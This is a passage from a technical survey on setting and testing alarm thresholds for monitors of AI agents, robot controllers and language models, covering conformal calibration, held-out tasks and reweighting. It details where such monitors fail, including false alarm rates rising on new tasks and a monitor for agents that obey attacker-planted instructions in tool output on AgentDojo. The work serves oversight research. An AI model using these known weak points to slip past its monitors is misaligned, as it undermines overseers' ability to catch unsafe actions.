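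The monitored system can also influence which scores the monitor receives. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports on a robot controller that replans more often when an uncertainty score is high. The threshold was calibrated on runs with a fixed planning schedule, with a target of 10% of scores exceeding it. The actual rate was 15.6% on other fixed-schedule runs and 33.3% on the controller's own runs. The increase appeared within every task, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain it. The controller produced more scores when they were high. The paper therefore claims its guarantee only for a monitor that runs on a fixed schedule and does not affect the robot. An agent monitor that triggers extra checks after a suspicious step would have the same problem.

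### Sampling tasks from deployment traffic

Random sampling from the deployment log makes the assumption more credible than any benchmark can. The operator first defines the population, for example all jobs that customers submitted last month, and fixes a rule for grouping trajectories into tasks, which should keep siblings together. If the operator is worried about novelty from new customers, each customer is one unit, however many different jobs it submits. The operator draws units at random, then draws the same number of trajectories at random from each and labels them. Fixing that number in advance also satisfies Mallick and colleagues' condition that sample size be unrelated to behaviour.

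An operator who cares only about the overall false alarm rate can use a less demanding design, which is to draw 500 safe trajectories one at a time from the whole log. This avoids the clustering in the running example, which arose because the operator picked 20 tasks first and then took 25 trajectories from each. Each draw is then about as informative as an independent one, tasks appear in proportion to their traffic, and the 476th score is again a valid threshold for the next safe trajectory from the same traffic. This design does not separately control the false alarm rate on rare or new tasks.

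Both designs require someone to read ordinary customer work and decide whether it was safe, which is slow and may conflict with privacy commitments. They also require the operator to log and score trajectories the same way during and after calibration. The log should record when an alarm halts a run, because that run's maximum score covers only the steps taken before the halt.

Random sampling removes the bias of choosing tasks by hand, but a sample of last month's tasks represents only last month. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* describes periodic recalibration on fresh data as the standard remedy after an update to the agent. For a monitor, the operator would also have to wait until users have discovered what the updated agent can do, because a sample from the first days will consist mostly of the same kinds of tasks as before.

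## Testing the threshold on tasks held out of calibration

An operator can test before deployment how a threshold behaves on new tasks by treating some known tasks as new. The operator keeps every trajectory from those tasks out of both the monitor's training data and the calibration set, fixes the monitor and the threshold, and then measures the percentage of safe trajectories on the withheld tasks that set off an alarm. If the target false alarm rate is 5% and the measured rate is 15%, the guarantee does not extend to tasks of that kind, even if its assumptions seemed reasonable.

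### Splitting by task instead of by trajectory

A random split of trajectories cannot reveal this problem, because it puts part of every task on each side. In the earlier example, 19 tasks have a false alarm rate of 3% and security testing has one of 43%, for an average of 5%. If the operator calibrates on a random half of the trajectories, the other half contains the same tasks in the same proportions, so its false alarm rate is also about 5%. If the operator instead withholds security testing, the other 19 tasks supply 475 safe trajectories, and split conformal prediction leaves 22 of them above the threshold. Only about 14 of them scored above the old threshold, so the new one is lower, and more than 43% of safe security-testing trajectories now set off the alarm.

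Withholding each task in turn gives 20 such rates. The operator can use them to find troublesome tasks, but their average is imprecise. If the rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average is uncertain by more than four points either way, so an average of 5% is compatible with a true rate of 9%.

The operator needs to withhold related tasks together, just as they count as one unit in calibration. If four tasks use the same code repository and the operator withholds only one, the monitor and the threshold still benefit from the other three.

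The clean design uses three separate sets of tasks, for training, calibration and testing. Safe work on the monitor's training tasks may well get lower scores than safe work on other tasks. If the operator calibrates on other trajectories from the training tasks, hierarchical exchangeability fails, because the monitor was trained on the calibration tasks but not on the deployment tasks. This happens even if the operator drew every task at random from one population.

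Some fresh trajectories from the calibration tasks are also worth keeping as a control. If the false alarm rate is too high on those too, the new tasks are not the cause.

Finally, the operator has to make every choice before looking at the results. Changing the layer, prompt or threshold afterwards turns the withheld tasks into training data. Gao recorded digital fingerprints of the thresholds before testing, ran each prospective test once, and kept failed runs in the data instead of replacing them.

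### Robot policies at three degrees of novelty

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026). A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor is a small network that estimates from the model's activations whether the attempt will fail. Failed attempts take the place of unsafe trajectories, and an alarm during a successful attempt is a false alarm.

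The main calibration test used 218 simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-X, with three degrees of novelty:

- **New task.** The researchers withheld 43 individual tasks, but similar tasks could remain in training.
- **New combination.** They withheld 56 tasks that combined familiar skills, objects and landmarks in ways absent from training.
- **New skill.** They withheld every task that used a particular skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects.

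There were eight skills, which gave eight runs, and three runs on each of the other two splits brought the total to 14.

In each run, Podolinsky and colleagues compared three ways of setting the threshold. Two were the marginal methods described earlier, one based on each attempt's maximum score and the other on a band that changes over time. For the third, Podolinsky's team used Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, to control false alarms and early detection together. Early detection means raising the alarm no later than the moment the attempt goes wrong.

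The researchers used Learn then Test to check 181 candidate thresholds. For each one, they calculated how unlikely the calibration results would be if the false alarm rate were above its maximum, and how unlikely they would be if the early detection rate were below its minimum. A threshold passed only if the results were unlikely enough in both cases. The method searches the thresholds in a fixed order from 40 starting points and divides a total error allowance of 10% among them, so with 90% confidence every threshold that passes meets both limits. If none passes, the method abstains from choosing a threshold.

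The table gives the share of runs in which the false alarm rate stayed within its target, first on fresh attempts at seen tasks and then on unseen tasks. The shares for joint certification cover only the runs in which it returned a threshold.

| False alarm target | Runs with a jointly certified threshold | Joint certification, seen / unseen | Maximum score, seen / unseen | Band, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
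| 10% | 0 of 14 | None | 57% / 50% | 71% / 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 86% | 57% / 14% | 64% / 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 71% | 57% / 21% | 79% / 21% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 100% / 75% | 57% / 7% | 79% / 7% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 86% | 57% / 0% | 71% / 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 100% / 60% | 64% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 100% / 40% | 71% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

The paper's abstract reports this as up to 86% for joint certification and at most 21% for the other methods. The 21% figure is too low, because the band reached 29% at the 15% target and the maximum-score threshold reached 50% at the 10% target.

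The comparison also favours joint certification because the method can abstain. At targets from 15% to 50%, it returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. At the 20% target, its threshold held on unseen tasks in five of the seven certified runs (71%), or 36% of all 14. The runs it skipped were probably harder, with a weaker monitor or less calibration data, while the other methods had to return a threshold for every run. The number of abstentions also depends on the researchers' choice to report the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

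The other is that a marginal guarantee holds on average across runs, not in every run. The maximum-score threshold met its 20% target in 57% of runs on seen tasks, which is about what the theory predicts. The calibration sets contained only 66 to 90 successful attempts. With 78 in the calibration set and 78 in the test set, a valid marginal threshold would show a false alarm rate of 20% or less in just under 60% of runs.

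Average rates are a fairer test of a marginal guarantee, and they still show a clear failure on unseen tasks. At the 20% target, the maximum-score threshold had an average false alarm rate of 19.2% on seen tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones. The band averaged 18.0% on seen tasks and 30.7% on unseen ones. Joint certification stayed below the target on unseen tasks, at 15.5%, but it averaged only 10.4% on seen ones. The next table pairs the two methods at targets where they gave similar false alarm rates on seen tasks.

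| Method and target | Average false alarm rate, seen tasks | Average false alarm rate, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Joint certification, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Maximum score, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% |
| Joint certification, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% |
| Maximum score, 25% | 25.1% | 48.7% |
| Joint certification, 40% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

The comparison is rough because the joint averages leave out the runs with abstentions, but new tasks raised the false alarm rate by a similar factor under both methods. Joint certification met its targets more often because it started with a higher threshold, which left room for part of the increase. An operator could get much the same effect with the simpler maximum-score method by setting a lower target false alarm rate than needed. Under either method, this extra margin means catching fewer failures in time. At the 20% target,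 joint certification caught 37% of failures on unseen tasks in time, compared with 62% for the maximum-score threshold.

The 14 runs also tested novelty on only ten distinct sets of withheld tasks, because the three new-task runs all withheld the same 43 tasks and the three new-combination runs shared their withheld tasks too. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares as trends for this reason. They pool the calibration results over all three splits, so those results can't show whether targets failed more often on new skills than on new tasks.

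The paper does report early detection separately for each split, as the average detection rate over false alarm rates up to 40%. It fell from 68% on seen tasks to 40% on new tasks, from 67% to 47% on new combinations, and from 68% to 39% on new skills. The new-task split was supposed to be the mildest shift, but detection fell almost as much there as on new skills, the most severe. An operator therefore can't judge how difficult a new task will be just from how much it shares with old ones.

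Some of the excess may arise because the researchers calibrated the monitor on the tasks they had trained it on, but tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. Calibrating on a third set of tasks, used for neither training nor testing, would show how much of the excess comes from that difference.

### Adding perturbed runs to the calibration set

Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a single failure monitor on many robot tasks and tested it on others in *SAFE* (2025), which Podolinsky and colleagues built on. They withheld three of ten tasks in one simulated benchmark and three of 13 on a real robot arm. They used the time-varying band as the threshold and calibrated it on successful attempts at the training tasks.

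Across five combinations of robot controller and benchmark, the false alarm rate on withheld tasks was close to its target in two and above it in three. No competing score met its target consistently either. Whether the false alarm rate met its target had little to do with how well the monitor told failures from successes. With the OpenVLA controller, the monitor's AUROC on withheld simulated tasks was only about 0.73, but its false alarm rate was close to the target. With the π0-FAST controller on the same benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84, but the false alarm rate was too high.

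The benchmark's simulator ends a successful attempt as soon as the robot finishes but lets a failed attempt run until time is up, so a monitor that merely counted steps could have separated successes from failures perfectly. For the AUROC comparison, Gu and colleagues therefore cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest. Agent benchmarks with a step limit can have the same flaw, and holding tasks out of calibration does not remove it.

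In a follow-up, *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (August 2026) tried to repair the threshold by making the calibration data more varied. They put distracting objects into the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the robot again, and added these attempts to the training set, the calibration set, or both. They then tested the monitor under other changes, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and some new tasks.

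Using the perturbed attempts for both training and calibration improved the main results in all four settings, two simulated and two real. F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 on the real robot with the π0 controller. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) rose from 0.33 to 0.45 and from 0.26 to 0.38 in the same two settings.

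Neither measure shows whether the false alarm rate met its target. In the real-robot setting with π0, a monitor that flagged every attempt would have an F1 of 0.73, well above the improved monitor's 0.54, even though its false alarm rate would be 100%. The researchers also averaged F1 over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%, most of which no operator would choose.

Their ROC-AUC differs from the AUROC used elsewhere in this subject, where 0.5 means chance. They plotted the detection and false alarm rates at each conformal target and measured the area under those points. If the thresholds never produced high false alarm rates, that part of the curve is missing and the area is small. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero. The measure can therefore improve when the thresholds cover a wider range of false alarm rates, even if the monitor ranks attempts no better.

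At the strict targets of 2% and 5%, adding perturbed attempts to the calibration set alone lowered F1 in all four settings. This would be expected if perturbed successes score higher than ordinary ones, because they would raise the threshold and the monitor would produce fewer alarms, both true and false. That may be the right correction for an operator trying to limit false alarms, but it can lower F1 because the monitor misses more failures.

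Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that perturbed data do not restore exchangeability. The new threshold is valid for the mixture of ordinary and perturbed attempts in the calibration set, and deployment may have a different mixture. The monitor generally did worse when they added every kind of perturbation they had devised, including altered lighting and textures, than when they added only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

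### Frozen thresholds on language models

Gao compared false alarm rates with their targets in four settings with language models. Two settings involved single requests. In one, the monitor predicted whether a request was high-stakes, and in the other, whether the model Llama-3.2-3B would refuse it. The other two settings involved agents. On AgentDojo, the monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, and on ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether a browser agent would fail its task. Gao set every threshold with the order-statistic bound at 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the main activation probe.

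| Setting | Safe units for calibration | AUROC | False alarms at 5% / 10% targets | Unsafe units caught at 5% / 10% targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0% / 2.0% | 50% / 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8% / 8.7% | 72% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0% / 18.7% | 5% / 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

In this table, "unsafe" means whatever the monitor was meant to detect, including refusals.

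The refusal dataset has a problem common in published splits, an overlap between training and test data. Of its 969 distinct test requests, 207 also appeared in the official training set, and 52 of those had been used for calibration. Gao therefore repeated the analysis on the 762 new requests. At the 10% target, the false alarm rate was 6.4% and the monitor caught 77% of refusals, so the overlap had not made the original result look better than it was.

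AgentDojo came closest to a test on new tasks, because training, calibration and testing each used different user tasks. Each case pairs a user task with an attack, and Gao ran the agent on it ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the threshold. At the 10% target, the activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 test cases with safe attempts (18.7%). A monitor based on the visible transcript and one that combined the transcript with activations each raised 15.

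If the cases are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14 false alarms. The threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, so a new safe case would have a 5/101 chance of exceeding it, which gives an expected 3.7 false alarms among 75 cases. Allowing for chance in both the calibration and test scores, Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more false alarms is 0.0017. This suggests that safe cases in the test set score differently from those in the calibration set.

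But the cases may not be independent, because the same user task appears with several attacks, and an agent reading the same inbox is likely to get similar scores each time. Gao reports the number of cases but not the number of user tasks. Suppose, as an extreme example, that the 100 calibration cases come from 20 user tasks and the 75 test cases from 15, with five cases per task that always receive the same score. The threshold then equals the highest of only 20 independent scores. Fourteen or more false alarms would require at least three of the 15 test tasks to score above all 20 calibration tasks, which happens about 7% of the time without any shift. The actual probability lies somewhere between 0.17% and roughly 7%.

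The false alarm rate also depended on the number of attempts per case. Gao recalibrated and retested the transcript monitor and the combined monitor using only the first one, three or five attempts from each case. At the 10% target, their false alarm rates were between 8.8% and 12.7%, compared with 20% for ten attempts. This analysis came after the main test and used fewer cases, so it doesn't overturn the result, but it makes a large, general shift between the two sets of tasks less convincing.

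Whether the scores shifted or the sample of tasks was unlucky may matter less to an operator than the outcome. A threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, with nominal 95% confidence, produced false alarms on nearly a fifth of cases built from new user tasks. If the cases were independent, their scores had shifted. Otherwise, the 100 calibration cases contained much less information than 100 independent cases would, and the stated confidence level was wrong from the start.

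### Too little data, a weak score or a misplaced threshold

Gao distinguishes three faults that can make a monitor perform badly on held-out tasks, each needing a different repair. One is too little independent data, as with the 23 calibration units from ST-WebAgentBench, and the remedy is to collect more independent units. Podolinsky and colleagues had the same problem with their real robot, where each run had only 12 to 14 successful calibration attempts, too few to certify any useful pair of targets.

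A monitor can also fail because its score doesn't separate safe cases from unsafe ones. On AgentDojo at the 5% target, Gao's main probe raised no false alarms but caught only two of 38 unsafe cases. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but would exceed the false alarm target. More calibration data would not solve this. On the refusal data, Gao moved examples from training to calibration, which allowed a less cautious threshold, but the monitor still missed its detection goal.

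Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a more complete breakdown when they withheld whole families of data. They studied detectors that check text against written rules, such as data-protection law. Their own detector averages a model's activations separately for compliant examples and violations, then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages. They fitted it on a pool of eleven datasets, some about regulation and others about harmful content, leaving out one dataset each time.

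The detector's AUROC averaged 0.73 on the dataset left out, down from 0.85 when the detector used examples from that dataset. A simple word-frequency model did equally well, which suggests that much of the usable signal was in the vocabulary. With an entire family withheld, either all the regulatory data or all the harmful-content data, the AUROC fell to 0.55 for one family and 0.48 for the other. Both are about chance, so no threshold would be useful.

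The detectors also ignored the rules they were supposed to apply. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case or swapped it for another, detection accuracy hardly changed. One guard model identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time but rarely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. A detector that ignores the rule cannot handle concept shift, and recalibrating it can only trade false alarms against misses.

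The third fault is a threshold that doesn't transfer even though the score still discriminates, and only this one is a calibration problem. In the same paper, for example, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard ranked compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its built-in threshold gave an F1 of only 0.16. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.80.

The paper's own detector needed a new threshold too. With a fixed threshold carried from one domain to another, the false alarm rate reached 77% to 94% at the setting intended to catch 95% of violations. The paper recommends reusing the detector within a family but recalibrating its threshold for each domain.

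These faults can occur together. On unseen robot tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues found both more false alarms at a given threshold and worse detection at a given false alarm rate. Recalibration could bring the false alarm rate back to its target, but the monitor would then miss more failures than it did on familiar tasks.

Reporting detection at a fixed false alarm target makes a weak score easier to spot. Huang and colleagues tested *PrefixGuard* on four agent benchmarks at a nominal 10% false alarm rate. The share of failed runs it caught, averaged over several warning horizons, ranged from 56% to 93% across the benchmarks. Calibration and test runs always came from the same benchmark, so detection can vary this much between kinds of work even when each kind has its own threshold.

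A monitor with a high detection rate can also raise its alarms late. On three of the benchmarks, two simpler monitors caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs at the same nominal target, but typically raised the alarm just before the run ended. An operator who wants time to intervene should therefore compare monitors on the time of the first alarm as well as the share of failures caught.

The labels also need checking. Like the robot studies, *PrefixGuard* treats successful runs as safe when setting its threshold. But when Huang and colleagues checked retail agents' runs against five explicit rules for using tools, they found violations in 21 of the 265 runs (8%) that the benchmark had counted as successful. If a monitor gave those 21 runs its highest scores, its correct alarms would be counted as false and would use up about four fifths of a 10% false alarm allowance.

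To find out which fault is present on a held-out task, an operator needs labelled safe and unsafe trajectories from that task. The operator can set a new threshold using half of the safe trajectories, check the false alarm rate on the other half, and count how many unsafe trajectories the monitor misses. If the new threshold restores the false alarm rate and the monitor still catches most unsafe trajectories, the old threshold was in the wrong place. If it restores the rate but the monitor misses nearly all of them, the operator needs a better monitor. If there are too few safe trajectories to set a finite threshold, the test cannot distinguish the two faults, although the AUROC on the same task may give an early indication.

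## Reweighting calibration data to match the deployment tasks

If a threshold is wrong only because the mix of tasks has changed, the operator can correct it without labelling new trajectories. The calibration set already contains scores for safe trajectories on each task, so the operator only has to weight each task in proportion to its share of deployment.

### A changed mix of known tasks

Suppose an agent's work is half coding and half browsing, and the operator independently draws 500 safe trajectories, 250 of each kind. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the 476th smallest score. Suppose two of the 24 trajectories above it are coding and 22 are browsing. The mix then changes to 10% coding and 90% browsing. At the old threshold, the false alarm rate is about 0.8% for coding and 8.8% for browsing, so the overall rate rises to 8%.

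Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, repair the threshold by giving each task a total weight equal to its share of deployment. With K tasks, the threshold is the smallest t at which

q₁F₁(t) + … + q_K F_K(t) ≥ 1 − α,

where qₖ is task k's share of safe deployment trajectories and Fₖ(t) is the share of its calibration scores at or below t. The 250 browsing trajectories split a weight of 90%, so each has 0.36%, while each coding trajectory has 0.04%. At most 5% of the weight may lie above the threshold, so at most 13 browsing trajectories may score above it, instead of 22.

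The false alarm rate is then at most α plus the largest value of qₖ/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of calibration trajectories from task k. This limit is 5.36% in the example. The proof applies the rank argument within each task. A new browsing trajectory is exchangeable with the 250 in the calibration set, and swapping it with one of them moves only 0.36% of the weight. An operator who needs the limit to be 5% can set α to 4.64%, which allows 12 browsing trajectories above the threshold.

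One poorly sampled task can push the false alarm rate well above its target. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a worst case to show that their bound is nearly tight. In it, there are five equally common tasks, one of which has only a single calibration trajectory, and the false alarm rate is 30% against a target of 20%. This happens only if that task's scores fall right around the threshold, so they expect a smaller increase in practice.

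The operator can estimate each task's share of deployment trajectories by counting tasks in an unlabelled sample. Estimating the shares from m trajectories adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the bound, or 0.1 percentage points for 999 trajectories.

### Weights for individual inputs

Deployment inputs don't always fall into a few groups. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration example its own weight instead. This method, weighted conformal prediction, uses the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how likely an input x is in deployment divided by how likely it is in calibration. For a monitor, x could be the user's request. In the example, w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for coding and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for browsing.

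The weights come from a variation on the rank argument. Imagine that the operator sees all n + 1 pairs of inputs and scores, but doesn't know which pair came from deployment. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in calibration. If pair i is the new one, the probability of the inputs is w(xᵢ)p(xᵢ) times p(xⱼ) for every other pair, which equals w(xᵢ) times the product of all n + 1 values of p. That product is the same whichever pair is new, and so is the probability of the scores given the inputs. The chance that pair i is the new one is therefore

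w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

Without a shift, every weight is 1 and each pair has the usual 1/(n + 1) chance of being the new one. In the example, a given browsing trajectory is nine times as likely to be the new one as a given coding trajectory.

The threshold is the lowest score such that the calibration trajectories scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new trajectory's weight, which the method places at infinity because that trajectory's score is unknown. For a new browsing trajectory, the total is 250 × 0.2 + 250 × 1.8 + 1.8 = 501.8, and 12 browsing trajectories may score above the threshold. For a new coding trajectory, 13 may, because less weight is placed at infinity. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the threshold, so the operator needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

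Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a new safe trajectory then sets off the alarm with probability at most α if two conditions hold. First, the relation between input and label must stay the same. For a monitor whose input is the request, this means that safe work on a given request must produce the same distribution of scores in calibration and deployment. An update to the agent can break this condition if it changes how the agent carries out the same requests. Second, any input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in calibration, because otherwise the likelihood ratio would divide by zero. The calibration trajectories should also be independent draws, so 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks do not qualify.

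Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the example, this is 500²/820, or about 305. The 500 trajectories are about as informative as 305 equally weighted ones, so the true false alarm rate varies more from one calibration set to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. They created a known shift by resampling the test data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted outcomes, and weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%. Coverage with weighting varied more between splits than ordinary coverage did without a shift. The smaller effective sample explained the extra variation, because the ordinary method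 varied by almost the same amount on unshifted data when its number of calibration points was cut to the effective sample size.

Reweighting leaves a very small effective sample size if the calibration set contains few examples of the tasks that are most common in deployment. Suppose that only five of the 500 calibration trajectories are browsing, and that browsing grows from 1% of the work to 99%. The effective sample size is then about five. Weighted conformal prediction also treats the new trajectory as if its score were infinite. A new browsing trajectory would carry 16.5% of the total weight, which is more than 5%, so the threshold for a 5% target is infinite.

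### A task with no calibration data

Now suppose the agent starts working on medical records, which make up 10% of deployment tasks and none of the calibration set. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by zero, so no finite weight exists.

Group-weighted conformal prediction treats every score from the missing task as infinite. Medical work's 10% share exceeds the 5% false alarm target, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. If medical work were only 2% of deployment, 3% would be left for the known tasks, and the threshold would be finite but higher than before. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that if the missing tasks' share exceeds the target α, any method whose guarantee holds for all distributions must sometimes give an infinite threshold. This is because safe medical trajectories might all score above any finite threshold, which alone would produce a false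 alarm rate of at least 10%.

An operator who ignores the medical work and meets a 5% target on everything else could have an overall false alarm rate of up to 14.5%. If the operator can recognise medical requests, they could instead turn the monitor off for those requests alone. The false alarm guarantee would then hold with a finite threshold for coding and browsing, but medical work would go unmonitored.

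Hierarchical conformal prediction can give a finite threshold for unseen tasks because it assumes that they come from the same population as the calibration tasks. Weighting doesn't need this assumption, which helps when the mix of known tasks changes systematically. But without that assumption, the calibration set provides no evidence about an unseen task.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled prompts

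Operators rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they usually have plenty of unlabelled deployment prompts. They can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, the weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant. On the aerofoil data, weights from both logistic regression and random forests gave an average coverage of 91.0%, about the same as the true weights. The random forests sometimes gave a point a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted data, which implied an infinite weight, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

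Kernel mean matching chooses weights without estimating probabilities, so that the weighted averages of many features of the calibration inputs match the averages in deployment. It also caps each weight. A simpler approach represents texts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and gives more weight to calibration examples whose embeddings are near the new input's. These similarity-based weights are not likelihood ratios, so the theorem for weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply to them.

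Errors in the weights loosen the guarantee. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès for weights ŵ estimated on separate data. When both sets of weights have an average of 1 over the calibration distribution, the false alarm rate is at most

α + ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the expectation is over calibration inputs. Suppose the operator thinks that browsing makes up 80% of deployment when it really makes up 90%. The estimated weights are 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.2 and 1.8, so the bound rises from 5% to 15%. This is very pessimistic for a mix of two tasks. Even if browsing caused every false alarm, the rate would rise only to about 5.6%. The general bound has to allow for errors that fall exactly on the inputs that set off the alarm.

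The operator can't compute this bound without knowing the true weights, but it does show that having a few unlabelled prompts that lead to unsafe trajectories matters little, even though the calibration set contains only safe ones. If one deployment trajectory in a thousand is unsafe, this mismatch adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the bound. Other methods avoid relying on a single set of estimated weights by covering a class of reweightings or by allowing a margin for any shift up to a fixed size.

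The weights are much harder to estimate for text than for five measurements of an aerofoil. A classifier can often separate two kinds of task almost perfectly from vocabulary alone. Suppose it gives 495 of the 500 calibration prompts a 0.1% probability of coming from deployment and the other five a 50% probability. Those five then have about 91% of the calibration weight, and the effective sample size is six. If a new prompt gets a probability of 99.9%, its own weight is over 99% of the total, which makes the threshold infinite.

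The classifier may also pick up differences that don't affect the monitor. If deployment prompts all mention a new customer's name, the classifier can separate them perfectly from calibration prompts, even if safe work for that customer scores the same as safe work for anyone else. When a simple variable drives the shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest weighting by that variable alone. For example, if only the mix of task types has changed, and requests within each type look the same as before, the operator can weight by task type and ignore the rest of the text. This is the group-weighted method described earlier, a sensible default for an operator with a reliable list of task types.

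### Unknown mixes of known domains

Sometimes an operator has a list of task types but doesn't know which type each new trajectory belongs to. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input belongs to each known domain, and weight the domains' calibration data by those probabilities. One version sets a separate threshold for each input, while another averages the classifier's output over the test set and uses a single threshold.

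They tested both versions on ImageNet photographs divided into 26 domains of three classes each, using 100 random mixes of the domains. Both versions reached the 95% coverage target on every mix, but ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some.

The theorems cover any mix of the known domains if the classifier is good enough. For the averaged version, the classifier's average prediction for each domain has to match that domain's share of the test data. The proof for the version with a threshold for each input has a gap. It treats an input as exchangeable with all the calibration data from its domain, even though the threshold depends on how uncertain the classifier's domain prediction is for that input. With two overlapping domains, a 10% target can produce a 15% error rate even when the classifier is perfect. The averaged version avoids this problem because it uses the same threshold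 for every input.

When domain labels are missing, Wang and colleagues keep only the calibration examples most similar to the new input and weight them by similarity. On the photographs, they kept the closest 10%, and the method maintained coverage on most of the mixes. They also used the method to detect false answers from the language model LLaMA-3-8B. The calibration set contained equal numbers of trivia questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the test sets mixed the two in varying proportions. The method kept the share of false answers caught closer to its target than ordinary conformal prediction did.

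No theorem covers this similarity-weighted version, and none of these experiments includes a domain missing from the calibration set. The work therefore supports correcting for an unknown mix of familiar tasks, but provides no evidence that the correction works for a new task.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their method, DS-CP, on new domains in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. DS-CP converts each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers and trains a classifier on the embeddings to estimate the weights. It then replaces the new prompt's weight, which is often far larger than any other, with the largest weight in the calibration set. This prevents one extreme prompt from making the threshold infinite and lets a whole batch of deployment prompts share one threshold.

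The replacement can't make up for information missing from the calibration set. Lin and colleagues show that the share of weight at infinity is at least 1/(n* + 1), where n* is the effective sample size, so a 5% target still gives an infinite threshold when n* is below 19. In the earlier example with an effective sample size of six, the share at infinity would fall from over 99% to about 15%, which is still too high.

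The experiments used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, divided into 17 subjects. The researchers calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open language models. Each question had six options, and the method returned a set of options that was supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and left fewer pairs far below the target, but its answer sets were slightly larger. The results were similar with three different embedding models and three kinds of classifier.

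The largest improvements came where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst, and Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. But a threshold that was more cautious everywhere might produce a similar pattern, because a hard subject has more right answers just beyond the old threshold. Their main comparison, with ordinary conformal prediction at the same target, can't fully separate the two explanations.

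The theorem for DS-CP applies to a new domain, but it includes a penalty for differences between the two domains' score distributions, which can't be measured without labels from the new domain. If safe medical work scored much higher than safe coding, the penalty could be large enough to make the bound useless, and a developer couldn't detect this from unlabelled prompts. The only real evidence that DS-CP helps on new tasks is therefore experimental. In the experiments, it improved coverage on most pairs of subjects but did not restore the guarantee.

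### Prompts that change over time

The methods so far compare the calibration set with one fixed batch of deployment data. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights as each prompt arrives, without seeing any labels after calibration. It estimates the likelihood ratio with several logistic models, each covering a period of a different length, and combines them according to their recent performance. It then uses the resulting threshold to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers, aiming for at least 90% of the filtered answers to contain no false claims.

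The researchers simulated four patterns of shift over 2,000 steps, using medical questions from MedLFQA and short biographies from WikiData. They compared CoFact with ordinary conformal prediction and with conditional conformal prediction, which aims for a guarantee within each group. The table gives the range of results across the four patterns.

| Method | MedLFQA: answers without false claims | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: answers without false claims | WikiData: claims kept |
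|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Conditional conformal prediction | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

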